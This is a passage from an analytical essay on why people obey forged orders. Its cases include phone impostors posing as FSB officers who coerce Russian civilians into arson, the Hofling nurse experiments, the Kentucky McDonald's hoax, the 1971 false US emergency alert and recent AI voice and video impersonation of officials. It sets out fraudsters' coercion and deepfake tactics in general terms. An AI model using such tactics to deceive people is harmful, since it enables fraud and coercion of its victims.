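The attacks came in bursts. At least 37 of the 2023 attacks took place in the six days from 29 July to 3 August, and 65 of the 2024 attacks between 13 and 27 December. Russians' obedience can't have risen so much for a fortnight and then fallen back, so the callers must have worked harder or found a better story. The yearly totals therefore depend on the callers' effort as well as on people's readiness to obey. The totals also evidently leave out at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the presidential election of March 2024, since only 27 of that year's 92 attacks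 fell outside the December burst.

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are scattered and measure different things. Small Wars Journal's *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (2026) describes a shift from arson to bombings. In August 2025 Russian security services stopped a plot in which callers had convinced or coerced five elderly women to bomb military sites. On Christmas Eve a car exploded as police officers approached it near a station outside Moscow, killing three people, including the young man in the car, who had apparently been following a caller's orders. Another bombing in February 2026 killed a policeman and the bomber.

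Sputnik's *Recruited via Telegram* (2026) reports an FSB statement that police and security officers had detained 56 people aged 12 to 24 since July 2025 for crimes committed under Ukrainian influence. All of them used the same dating and chat service, but the statement doesn't mention callers posing as officers. However, in December 2026 the Interior Ministry warned that people posing as law-enforcement officers were still forcing others to carry out attacks by threatening them with prosecution, according to RT's *МВД* (2026).

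### Loyal victims

Mediazona also read 45 published verdicts, 24 of which retell the defendants' testimony in detail. None of the convicted had clearly opposed the war. Many of their character references call them patriots, or mention that they supported the president or never complained about the fighting.

Ekaterina Babaeva, a 49-year-old from a village in the Nizhny Novgorod region, had a son serving in Ukraine as an airborne officer. She and another son, aged 17, attacked a recruitment office because callers had convinced them it was part of an FSB operation. Another caller told Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old in St Petersburg, that helping was her duty as a citizen and a conscientious person. She did as he asked and went home expecting thanks. When officers knocked at two in the morning, she opened the door calmly, because it hadn't occurred to her that they had come about a crime.

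Fear played a part in Kurbanova's case, since the callers also threatened her with a large debt, but she seems mainly to have trusted the people she thought she was helping. Impostors can use such trust without frightening anyone, and it is common in Russia. In a September 2024 survey cited by Small Wars Journal, 63% of Russians agreed that people should trust the security services, and 80% said the same of the president.

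The Russian journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan give fear more weight. In an article for CEPA, an American research centre, they argue that victims feel so defenceless before the security services that they would rather follow foolish instructions than question them. Their main example is a 16-year-old girl whom police stopped outside the city hall in Volgodonsk with a bomb in her rucksack. Callers claiming to be from the FSB had threatened her with prison for treason. They told her the bag contained money and that delivering it to a corrupt official would clear her. The deception lasted several days, and she never contacted the police. But she said she believed she was helping the state, so her case can support either explanation.

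In terms of the earlier model, the callers' threats raise the penalty for questioning a genuine order. Someone who hears that the FSB suspects him of sending money to Ukraine has good reason not to call the FSB to check. The threat is believable because Russian courts do impose such punishments. In 2024 one sentenced a woman with Russian and American citizenship to 12 years in prison for donating about $50 to a Ukrainian charity. Meduza's *You gave your word that you'd help the FSB!* (2024) describes these frauds as exploiting a fear of prosecution that had grown along with the number of treason cases.

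Some victims had doubts. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, found the caller's story unconvincing and refused to attack a recruitment office. The supposed FSB officer then hinted at what he could do to Vaitzel's family, and Vaitzel gave in. Olga Gulyaeva, a 48-year-old from the Altai, tried to refuse to damage a ballot box. A supposed police lieutenant told her refusing would make her an accomplice of the criminals, and forbade her to mention their conversations to anyone.

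These two come closer to supporting the first claim than Malet's colonels do, because they doubted an order and obeyed it under threat. But they seem to have feared refusing the order more than asking about it, and a defendant's account of pressure in court will naturally favour the defendant. Doubt could also end without any threat. Eduard Ovcharenko, a sailor in the Far East, hesitated until he received a picture of an official-looking document that assigned him the task. He looked for proof but accepted it from the person he was supposed to be checking, as General Hulin did when he asked Malet for his orders.

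### The people standing beside them

In several cases someone close to the victim recognized the deception at once. The son of Elena Degtereva, a cleaner in Komsomolsk-on-Amur, told her that the callers were fraudsters and stood in her way, but she pushed past him. When the boss of Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her the same thing, she answered that she was working with the FSB and had signed an agreement not to talk about it.

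The son and the boss lived under the same government as the victims and had the same reasons to fear the FSB, so fear of the secret police can't by itself explain why the victims believed the callers and these two didn't. The victims had spent days or weeks in contact with people who told them to keep silent, and many had already lost their savings. One 82-year-old in Perm spoke to the callers 155 times in nine days. That kind of pressure can wear anyone down under any political system, and telephone hoaxers have got people to obey them in the United States, where there is no secret police to fear.

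The regime does make a difference when impostors demand secrecy. Many people would be suspicious if a bank asked them to tell nobody, but the same request sounds normal coming from a secret service. It also stops victims from consulting relatives and colleagues, who often judged the caller better than the victims did.

It remains strange that the content of these orders didn't give them away. The FSB was supposedly asking a pensioner to burn a Russian army building, and a legality test should have stopped her. Galina Ivanova, 76, set fire to a minivan near a St Petersburg recruitment office and shouted "Glory to Ukraine" while on the phone to a man she believed was an FSB agent.

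Small Wars Journal's explanation is that the government tells Russians that enemies have penetrated everything, so a group of traitors inside the local recruitment office sounds possible. Security officers have also had much more contact with ordinary people since 2022, and some of them do use deception. *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025), by the Russian human rights group Memorial, describes how law-enforcement agencies fabricate cases of terrorism and treason. In March 2026 an FSB branch in the Urals described a "social experiment" in which it had looked for people willing to commit sabotage for money, according to Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026). It found ten in three hours and handed those who agreed over to law enforcement.

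When real officers ask citizens to commit crimes as part of secret operations, such a request doesn't show that a caller is an impostor. Similarly, in Napoleon's Paris, the fact that a decree was unconstitutional was little evidence of forgery. This advantage for forgers seems better supported than victims' fear of asking questions, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the victims felt.

### Saboteurs who wanted the money

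Obedience explains much less about another group of attackers. Mediazona counted at least 240 people under 18 whom Russian authorities had detained for sabotage or terrorism since the invasion. Investigators attributed 205 of these cases to a desire for money and only six to scammers' influence. Five of the teenagers said they opposed the war, and the motives of the rest are unclear. Most of the teenagers had answered anonymous offers of work, and some thought they were helping with insurance fraud. They knew they were doing something shady and had no wish to serve the state.

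Investigators assigned these motives, and they have reasons to prefer greed to gullibility, since a child who was tricked might get some sympathy. Even so, 205 to six is a big difference. Among teenagers at least, people who want something burned in Russia seem to have more success promising money, from about 10,000 rubles ($130) upwards, than impersonating the FSB. Counting every such attack as obedience would therefore overstate what impostors achieve.

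### How the courts treated the victims

Russian courts mostly treated deceived people as criminals who had meant to do what they did. Of the 56 verdicts that Mediazona had found by January 2025 in cases where callers had organised the attack, 30 were suspended sentences and 13 were prison terms. Courts punished opponents of the war more harshly, sending most of those convicted of arson to prison, 24 of them for ten years or more.

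The sentence depended largely on the charge. Olga Morozova, a 77-year-old from Kaluga, got a one-year suspended sentence for attempted arson, while Kurbanova got ten years for much the same act, charged as terrorism. Babaeva got 13 years and her teenage son four and a half. *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office arson* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) reports that Ivanova also got ten years, although forensic experts in a separate fraud case believed she had been manipulated. In 23 of the 45 verdicts Mediazona read, judges decided that the defendants had colluded with the people who robbed them. In 39, the defendants fully confessed, even where their own testimony described a deception.

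The harsh sentences don't appear to have made people check callers more carefully. Like Colonel Soulier in 1812, Kurbanova had no doubt that her orders were real, so the penalty for being fooled didn't deter her. The sentences may even help the callers, because someone who becomes suspicious after starting to cooperate has to confess to the real FSB to ask it for help.

But many Russians do contact the FSB. Its hotline received almost 147,000 calls in 2025, a third more than the year before, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026). Most of those calls may not have been about impostors, but they suggest that Russians aren't too frightened to call the secret police at all. Mediazona's court records show why some people obeyed impostors, but not how common obedience was, because people who hung up, or checked and discovered the deception,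 don't appear in criminal verdicts.

### Ukraine

Russian agents use the same method in Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), warns that these agents pose as SSU officers or police, threaten people with prosecution on invented charges, and offer to drop the case if they carry out a task. The charge can be as minor as buying medicine from a Russian website. The tasks range from watching someone to burning military vehicles and preparing bombings. The SSU and the police uncovered dozens of these recruitment attempts in 2026.

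In one case in Zaporizhzhia, two people acting separately tried to destroy a communications facility and a civil registration office. Both had been looking for partners online, and callers who claimed to be from the SSU had then contacted them about the people they had met there.

Fear of prosecution also helps impostors in Ukraine, which has an elected government, so its usefulness isn't limited to autocracies. But Ukraine has been under martial law since 2022 and prosecutes people who help the enemy. Being accused of dealing with Russia is probably as alarming in Kharkiv as being accused of dealing with Ukraine is in Kursk. Comparing the two countries therefore shows more about countries at war than about the rule of law in peacetime.

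Forged orders might be easier to reject in Ukraine than in Russia because of what the SSU tells citizens. It says that it works only within the law, never sets them dubious "tasks" and never sends official documents through messaging apps. If Ukrainians believe this, they can reject a forged order from its contents and how it arrived, without having to judge the caller's voice or papers. The FSB could say the same, but it would be harder to believe from an agency whose officers set traps of this kind. The SSU also has an obvious interest in looking law-abiding, and its warning includes no figures on how many people heeded it.

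Russia's 92 attacks in 2024 and Ukraine's dozens of attempts in 2026 can't show that Russians are easier to fool, because the two figures measure different things. Mediazona counted attacks, most of which somebody at least tried to carry out, while the Ukrainian services counted recruitment attempts they had uncovered, which must include some that failed.

The callers also differ between the two countries. Ukrainian officials blame Russian intelligence for the calls in Ukraine, but nobody has established who all the callers in Russia are. Fraudulent call centres were operating in Ukraine before the war, and Mediazona couldn't determine who brought them into the war or on what terms. Ukrainian authorities distance themselves from the calls, while Russian prosecutors say that groups connected with Kyiv pay for them. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian agents very likely carry out or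 assist the campaign, but nobody can confidently attribute any particular attack. A commercial fraud network and an intelligence service may choose different targets and spend very different amounts of time on each target.

Above all, nobody has counted the calls. If callers asked 1,000 Russians to burn something in 2024 and 92 did, about one in eleven obeyed, but if they asked 100,000, the rate was about one in 1,100. The second figure might be nearer the truth, because telephone fraud is very common in Russia. Soldatov and Borogan cite an estimate by the security company Kaspersky that phone scammers approached half of all Russians in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the mobile operator MTS recorded a 30% rise in scam calls that year, and that an executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, expected thefts to reach as much as 360 billion rubles. Most of these callers wanted only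 money, so we can't infer from these figures how many people were asked to commit arson.

Finally, both governments use these cases in their war with each other. The FSB would rather blame enemy manipulation than discontent, and the SSU wants to show that it is catching Russian agents. A defendant in either country has good reason to say that somebody tricked him.

### Civilians, contractors and officers

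The Russian evidence is strongest for civilians who had never dealt with the FSB and didn't know how its officers work. The people in Mediazona's records include pensioners, a clerk, a cleaner and a bulldozer driver. The service's name was nearly all the evidence they had, and it both reassured and frightened them. This gives the first claim some support, since a feared and secretive service is easier to impersonate to people who don't know what it would really ask of them. Pavlenko's customers show that organisations can be just as careless when the supposed authority is useful to them.

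A trained officer is harder to deceive in this way. He usually knows who commands him, how orders arrive, and which number reaches the duty desk. If a caller claiming to be from the FSB told him to burn a recruitment office, he would have to ignore both his own superior and common sense to obey. His colleagues would notice if he spent nine days on the phone with a stranger. He can also often ask about an order as part of his job, while a pensioner who calls the FSB has to explain why it might be investigating her.

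The callers seem to have understood this. After police arrested Degtereva, the man who had directed her was still on the line. He threatened to set the officers on fire the next day, rather than trying to order them in the FSB's name to release her.

But officers, unlike civilians, are used to obeying secret orders, and they may know from experience how dangerous it is to obstruct the security service, as the deference to the KGB in 1991 suggests. An impostor who knew the right names and procedures might do better with an officer than with a pensioner if he asked for something ordinary, such as a file or a prisoner. The Russian cases don't test this, because the callers asked civilians to do things that no officer would expect to be told to do.

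## Do people in rule-of-law states check more? Experiments and hoaxes

Two hospital experiments, a ten-year series of telephone hoaxes and a mistaken emergency alert show that many people don't check orders even when they could do so safely. Some of the Russians who attacked recruitment offices for callers who claimed to be from the FSB had doubts they didn't dare to act on. An American nurse, by contrast, can ask who is calling without risking prison, and an American restaurant manager can ring the local police. If fear is what keeps people from checking orders, people in these jobs should have checked far more often than they did.

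### An unknown doctor

In 1966 the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on 22 hospital nurses. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse on her ward and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the order when he arrived. The box listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Astroten was a harmless substance that the researchers had invented, and an observer stopped each nurse before she could give it.

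The nurse had never heard of Dr Smith, hospital rules forbade her to take drug orders by telephone, the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, and the dose he ordered was twice the limit. She could have asked the switchboard whether the hospital employed a Dr Smith, or waited for him to arrive. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. The sample was small, so the rate among similar nurses could have been as low as about 77%, which is still a large majority.

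Hofling and colleagues also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would not comply. People's predictions about their own caution are evidently unreliable here, and officials in any country who say they would always verify a strange order may be just as wrong.

*Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, an article on the educational website Simply Psychology, reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but assumed that a dose a doctor had chosen must be safe. The others misread the label and never noticed the overdose, so fear of asking can't explain why they complied.

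Fear may have affected the rest. In later interviews, the nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nurses didn't obey, according to Simply Psychology. In the earlier model, this annoyance is a small penalty for questioning a genuine order, but a nurse might face it every week. Doctors had also broken the rule against telephone orders so often, merely for convenience, that a telephone order no longer looked unusual. Services that routinely give criminal orders by word of mouth lose the same warning sign.

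### A familiar drug and a colleague to ask

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with three changes. The caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses could talk to each other as they normally would. The caller also gave the name of a hospital doctor the nurses knew, which should have made him more convincing.

Only 2 of the 18 nurses (11%) in the 1977 experiment obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a revision card for students. In the earlier experiment, 95% did. Even with such small samples, the plausible ranges for the two rates don't overlap, because the rate among nurses like those in 1977 was probably no higher than about 35%.

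According to the revision card, the nurses' greater knowledge explains the result, but the chance to talk to colleagues may have mattered as much. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, so the two effects can't be separated. Nursing had also changed in the eleven years between the studies, and nurses in 1977 may have been more willing to challenge a doctor for other reasons.

Knowing the drug probably mattered more for noticing a bad order, and consulting a colleague for acting on it. A nurse who knows the usual dose of Valium notices that something is wrong without reading the box, whereas half of Hofling's compliant nurses never noticed a problem. Once she has a doubt, she can quickly check it with a colleague without accusing the doctor of anything. A colleague would have been less help to a nurse who had no doubts, or who was asking about a drug that neither of them had ever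 seen.

Neither condition necessarily exposes an impostor, though. The Valium order was suspicious because the dose was dangerous, whoever ordered it. If the caller had ordered a normal dose in the same doctor's name, most of the nurses would probably have given it, and nobody would have learned that the call was false. As with the legality test, checking the content of an order protects people only against a forger who asks for something visibly wrong.

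### A policeman on the telephone

Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer telephoned McDonald's and other American fast-food restaurants and persuaded managers to detain and search employees. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Acree, 2009). Press reports put the total for all the chains at about 70, in some thirty states. These figures count only the successes that came to light. Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so the figures don't show how likely an American manager was to obey.

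The ruling describes a call made at about five in the afternoon on 9 April 2004 to an assistant manager at a restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky. The caller said he was investigating a theft and gave a description that she thought fitted an 18-year-old employee who had just finished her shift. For more than three hours the manager and others detained the young woman on his instructions, although she kept objecting and asking to leave, and one of them assaulted her. They could have phoned the police station at any time to check what he said.

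A cook could also have made that call. When the manager asked him to guard the employee, he spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the manager in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and walked out. He thought no policeman should be asking for this, so he didn't need to know whether the caller was one. But he went back to work without telling anyone outside, and the caller had the manager bring in her fiancé instead.

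Much later, the manager handed the phone to a maintenance worker. The worker and several other employees decided the call was a fraud and ended it. Someone then phoned the manager's superior, who came to the restaurant and called the police.

The Kentucky hoax needed several people to cooperate, but one refusal didn't stop it because the caller could replace the cook who refused. His refusal would have ended the hoax only if the caller had needed him in particular, or if he had reported the call. The maintenance worker did no more checking than the cook, as far as the ruling shows, but he and his colleagues reached a conclusion about the caller and acted on it together.

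The manager's belief also put real authority behind the impostor's instructions. Acree points out that the employee faced the true authority of her supervisors as well as the false authority of the police. Similarly, a soldier whose captain has accepted a forged order faces the authority of a real superior.

### What the courts decided

The fiancé went to prison on three felony charges. McDonald's dismissed the assistant manager, who later entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Prosecutors charged a Florida security guard with making the call, but a jury acquitted him.

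The employee sued McDonald's, and a jury awarded her about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. It also awarded $1.1 million to the assistant manager, who argued that the company's silence about earlier hoaxes had caused her serious distress. ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search* reports that the jurors blamed McDonald's and the caller equally. The trial judge nevertheless made McDonald's liable for the full amount. The appeal court reduced the manager's punitive damages but upheld the rest of the judgment.

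The jury found that neither assistant manager had been negligent. Acree warns against reading the verdict as approval of everything they did, but it suggests that most or all of the twelve jurors didn't expect a shift manager to see through a false policeman. In an older Kentucky case, from 1949, the court expected even less of the person detained. A railway inspector claiming to be a detective had ordered a man into a car over some supposedly stolen golf clubs. The judges didn't think the man was "required to stop and inquire" whether the order was within the inspector's authority.

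So before the call, American law gave the manager little reason to worry about being fooled. In the model, her penalty for acting on a forgery was low and uncertain, and such calls were so rare that she may never have thought about it. Russian courts sentenced some deceived arsonists to ten years or more in prison. Neither approach seems to have made people check, because those who received the calls in both countries mostly believed what they heard.

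The verdict put pressure on McDonald's, which had far more information because its legal department had recorded the earlier hoaxes. Acree finds that the evidence supported the conclusions that managers at headquarters had deliberately chosen not to train or warn restaurant staff, and that proper training or warning would have kept the hoaxes from succeeding again. McDonald's, however, told ABC News that it had given restaurant managers guidance about such calls several times before 2004 and included specific instructions in the training manual at every American restaurant.

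Both accounts could be partly true. A company can print a warning in a manual that a busy assistant manager never reads, and a jury can reasonably say that this isn't training. Nobody compared warned restaurants with unwarned ones, so the claim that training would have prevented the hoaxes is untested. It is plausible, because an employee who had heard of the hoax would only have needed to recognise it. Short warnings also helped in the phishing experiment, though they appeared on the emails themselves, when employees needed them.

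### An alert with the right code word

Broadcasters had far better means of checking an order than a restaurant manager did. In 1971 the United States relied on the Emergency Broadcast System to warn the public of an attack and put the president on the air. A military warning centre in Colorado sent the alert by teleprinter through the news agencies Associated Press and United Press International. Every three months, each station received a sealed envelope with each day's secret code words. After an authentic alert, stations with a special permit had to broadcast the warning, and the others had to go off the air after telling their audiences where to tune.

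At about 9:30 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 20 February 1971, a civilian clerk in Colorado was due to send the weekly test of the national emergency warning system. He loaded the wrong tape and sent a real alert with the correct code word for the day, "hatefulness". The system had carried only tests for ten years. Although the alert was an accident, every station received what a perfect forger would have sent, an order through the right channel with the right code word.

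Broadcasting (1971), a trade magazine, telephoned stations around the country the following week. Most of those it reached had doubted the alert because it came exactly when they expected a test. They waited and looked for confirmation, often by listening to the main emergency station in their area. Many others hadn't doubted the alert, but said the cancellation had already arrived by the time somebody brought the message into the newsroom. By a later estimate, only about a fifth of the stations that received the alert followed the procedure completely. No reliable figures show how many of the rest doubted the message, missed it or couldn't find their instructions.

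The Chicago station WGN followed its instructions. Its staff matched the code word within two minutes, checked it again with the engineer at the transmitter, and began broadcasting the warning eight minutes after the message finished printing. Two minutes later, United Press International reported that the alert was a mistake, and WGN stopped. The official authentication missing from that notice arrived 27 minutes later. A station that also required a correct code before accepting a cancellation would have kept warning its listeners of a national emergency for nearly half an hour.

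Other stations used evidence that the sender of the message didn't control:

- In Washington, the main stations had a direct line to the White House, and nothing had come over it.
- At one New York station, the bells that should have accompanied a real alert hadn't rung.
- Another station noticed that the ABC network wasn't sending emergency reports.
- At Channel 44 in Chicago, a former employee recalls in an account published by the Goethe-Institut, the code word matched, and an engineer flicked through the other channels to see what they were showing.
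- WTIC in Connecticut also established that the alert was an error and stayed with its normal programmes, according to the WTIC Alumni Site.

One New York executive told Broadcasting that the odds against a real emergency arriving at test time were astronomical. A rough calculation supports him. If a real attack happens once a century, the chance of one starting in any particular five minutes is about one in ten million. If a clerk picks up the wrong tape once in a thousand tests, an emergency alert that arrives at test time is about 10,000 times more likely to be a clerk's mistake than an attack. The code word doesn't change these odds, because it would be correct in both cases. The figures are invented, but the stations' reasoning would hold even if either figure were far off.

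This reasoning would also have led stations to ignore a genuine attack that began on a Saturday morning. Broadcasting notes that the system was supposed to work within five minutes. Even WGN, which checked only the code, took longer. Senators complained about the stations' response as well as the clerk's mistake. John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, thought the tests had become so routine that many stations paid too little attention to the message, which from his point of view showed that they would reject a genuine order.

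The government responded by telling the news agencies to confirm any alert with officials before passing it on. Previously, the agencies had relayed alerts automatically. The change caused a short delay, but thousands of stations no longer had to judge for themselves whether an alert was genuine.

The stations did no better than the Soviet missile centres that received a mistaken combat alert a few years later, nearly all of which did not act on it. In both countries, many people rejected an authentic-looking order because nothing else suggested a war. The two rates can't be compared closely, because a television engineer in Chicago and a rocket officer near Moscow differ in so many ways. But the two cases don't support the idea that citizens of a democracy are more ready to doubt official messages.

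Ordinary Americans also look for a second source when checking has no downside. In February 2005, people across Connecticut received another mistaken alert, this one ordering everyone to leave the state. They stayed, and later studies found that the most common reaction was to change the channel or seek confirmation elsewhere.

### Obedience from country to country

Experiments modelled on Stanley Milgram's work at Yale provide the largest set of comparisons between countries. Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

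Milgram had expected Americans to be less obedient than people in other nations, and he meant the Yale results as a baseline for comparison. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* reports that in later studies, the average rate of full obedience was 60.94% in American studies and 65.94% in foreign ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The difference is about 0.1 on a standard scale for comparing two percentages, where 0.2 counts as a small effect. The gap between the two nurse experiments is about 2 on the same scale.

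Obedience rates in individual studies varied widely around these averages, from 31% to 91% in the United States and from 28% to 87.5% abroad. The rate was 42% in India, about 50% in Spain and about 80% in Germany and Austria, according to an open psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges. All four countries were democracies when the experiments took place, so the system of government can't explain a spread of nearly forty points. In Jordan, a monarchy then under martial law, a 1978 experiment with students produced a rate of about 63%, almost the same as the American average.

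Much of the spread probably comes from how each team ran its experiment. Across 21 versions of Milgram's own study, with 740 participants, the overall obedience rate was 43.6%, but it depended heavily on details such as how legitimate the experimenter seemed and whether other people urged the volunteer to stop. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only 9 out of 40 obeyed to the end. If one change can have that effect among Americans in one city, small differences between laboratories could easily be mistaken for differences between nations. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999), a review of this research, warns against drawing broad conclusions before establishing what the experiments have and haven't found.

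These studies are also a poor test of forged orders, because they measured whether volunteers would refuse an order, not whether they would verify it. The man giving Milgram's orders really was in charge of the experiment, and Yale would have confirmed this to any volunteer who telephoned. A high obedience rate in one country might mean that people there would also believe an impostor, or only that they would obey a real superior, and the experiments can't show which.

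The same problem limits what they can show about people's attitude to hierarchy. Some cultures accept large inequalities of power more readily than others, and their members might plausibly fall more often for a message from a false superior. To test this, researchers would have to measure that attitude in individual employees, send them such a message, and see who checked it. National obedience rates can't replace these individual measurements, because people within a country differ a great deal. The company phishing experiment came closer to measuring deception, but it took place in one firm, so it can't be used to compare countries.

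### Law, training and colleagues

The hospital experiments are the best evidence against a purely legal explanation. American nurses worked under the rule of law in both 1966 and 1977, yet their compliance fell from 95% to 11%. The hospitals in the earlier experiment had a written rule against the order, but the nurses ignored it because doctors did. Law seems to have mattered more after the harm was done, when the Kentucky courts made it expensive for a company to keep quiet about a known hoax. An employer in an autocracy may never face such a lawsuit, and a ministry there can suppress news of the first case, so the next office called won't have heard of it. This could give rule-of-law states an advantage, although it takes years to work and didn't protect the employee in Mount Washington from the hoax.

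The evidence for training is weaker than one might expect, since it rests mainly on the finding in that lawsuit. The 1971 alert is also a reason for caution. Broadcasters had practised every week for a decade, and many had learned to assume that the message was always a test. That assumption protected them from a false alert but would have hurt them in a real one. Training that tells people about a particular deception is probably more useful than a drill that only makes an order familiar.

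There is better evidence for talking to a colleague, though a colleague who only objects may achieve little. In one version of Milgram's experiment, most volunteers stopped after seeing two others refuse. But according to Behavioral Scientist, someone else's protest had almost no effect in two later replications, an American one from 2009 and one staged as a French television game show. The manager in Kentucky also carried on after the cook protested. The nurses in 1977 could ask colleagues who knew the drug, and the radio stations could hear that neighbouring stations were still playing music. In both cases, other people supplied information about the order rather than just disapproval of it.

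These conditions don't require a democracy, since a hospital under a dictator can also stock familiar drugs and let its nurses talk to each other. Of the two, an autocrat is more likely to take away the chance to consult colleagues, as Saddam Hussein did when he forbade neighbouring commanders to communicate. An Iraqi corps commander who received a puzzling order was then about as isolated as a nurse alone on her ward when Dr Smith phoned, and he had much more to lose by asking.

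## Does AI forgery change the comparison?

The man who telephoned American restaurants could hold only one conversation at a time, and he posed as a policeman his victims had never met. AI software can imitate a particular person's writing, or their voice or face in recordings and video calls known as deepfakes, well enough to convince people who know that person. It also lets one operator run many such conversations at once.

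The software can also answer questions. In 1944 the plotters needed Stauffenberg in Berlin because only he could credibly answer the commanders who rang to ask about their orders. A program that imitated General Fromm could have taken all their calls at once. But it would have persuaded few commanders who had already heard on the radio that Hitler was alive.

Cheap forgeries help a forger most when he needs only one person to obey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of officers would obey a given forgery in a service that welcomes questions, and 3% would in one that punishes them. With a single attempt, the forger is three times as likely to succeed in the second service. With 300 attempts, he fools at least one officer about 95% of the time in the first service and almost always in the second, so the difference in culture hardly matters.

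That calculation leaves out officers who raise the alarm. Suppose the forger contacts officers one after another until one either obeys or reports him. If 1% obey and 10% report him, he succeeds about one time in eleven, however many officers he can reach. If 3% obey and 1% report him, he succeeds three times in four. Quick reporting may therefore protect a service from mass forgery better than making each officer a little more careful. Officers in autocracies may be less willing to tell their superiors about a strange order, but they can also report it to a secret police that wants such reports.

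### Officials deceived in 2025 and 2026

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio* quotes a State Department cable saying that the impostor used AI and contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. According to Fortune (2025), the department warned all its embassies and consulates that the impostor might also be imitating other officials. KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, a Reuters report, says the likely aim was to get information or access to accounts. The impostor apparently did not forge an order.

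In May 2026 Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's chief adviser, took a call from a man posing as Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council. Matulionis knew Umerov and was "almost convinced" by the voice, according to Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026). He inferred that the caller had used AI. The phone number seemed correct, but only the last four digits turned out to match. The Russian pranksters Vovan and Lexus published a recording of the call, though Matulionis suspected that Russian intelligence was behind it. The Estonian president's security adviser also spoke to someone posing as Umerov, according to Razomua's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*.

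The same duo deceived Thanos Dokos, the Greek prime minister's national security adviser, in a video call. "It was live, I could see him," he said afterwards, in an interview cited in To Vima's *Russian Pranksters Mock Athens Over Dokos Hoax Call*. The government blamed highly advanced AI. Vovan replied that they had simply written to Dokos's office from a Gmail address and received an answer. Each side had a reason to tell the story that way, because being fooled by a Gmail message is more embarrassing for a government than being fooled by advanced AI, and pranksters like to embarrass governments. Both accounts could be true, in which case the office could have prevented the deception by confirming the appointment with Umerov's staff before the call.

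In November 2026 it emerged that Vovan and Lexus had also deceived OpenAI. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the company's national security staff had thought they were talking to a Ukrainian official. According to *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026), the call lasted 17 minutes, and a genuine Ukrainian official in San Francisco had offered to arrange it after the pranksters contacted him. The official's good faith helped the pranksters, as Colonel Soulier's had helped Malet.

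These victims worked in democracies, but this doesn't show that democracies are easier to fool, because the callers chose whom to target. *Playing Telephone* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology's study of hoax calls to leaders, notes that Vovan and Lexus, who made most of the calls in its database, rarely target friends of the Kremlin. They also deceived many politicians with forged letters and false accounts before convincing voice copies were available, so AI improved a method that already worked.

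One case comes from a much less free place, the authoritarian Russian region of Chechnya. Its human rights commissioner, Mansur Soltayev, received an urgent request for money that seemed to come from a respected acquaintance. New Dosh's *The Chechen Ombudsman described how scammers tried to impersonate his voice* reports that Soltayev asked for a voice message and got one in what sounded like the man's real voice, but fraudsters had generated it with AI. In the terms of the earlier model, he was willing to check, but his check had become less likely to expose a forgery, and he didn't know it.

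Fraudsters can also fake a whole meeting. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a message in the name of the Secretary to the Cabinet that invited a member of the public to a video conference. The prime minister and other officials from Singapore and abroad appeared to attend. Each additional official must have made the meeting seem more credible to the victim, but the same fraudsters had faked them all. An AI-written summary, OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning* (2026), describes callers who posed as the minister's secretary and then connected their victims to a fake minister.

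The closest parallels to forged official orders come from companies. American prosecutors have charged three men over a $129 million scheme in which they allegedly used AI to impersonate executives, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026). None of these cases shows an officer moving troops, arresting anyone or releasing a prisoner because of an AI-made order.

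### The checks that still work

A familiar voice convinced Major Remer in 1944, but a voice, a face on a screen or a distinctive writing style is now weak evidence of someone's identity. An official-looking document also proves little, as the Russian sailor who asked for one discovered.

A call-back like General Juste's in 1981 still works if the officer calls a number he already has. If he calls a number the caller supplied, he may reach the forger again. The check also fails if the forger controls the telephone exchange, as the KGB did at Foros in 1991, or if the person who answers doesn't know which orders are genuine. AI doesn't cause either of these last two failures, though a capable AI might help someone take over an exchange.

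AI can't fake a meeting in person, so delivering orders face to face protects an officer who knows the general by sight. But a stranger in uniform can still fool someone who doesn't, as Wilhelm Voigt did in Köpenick. Meetings are also slow, so an army can require them for a few important orders but not for routine ones.

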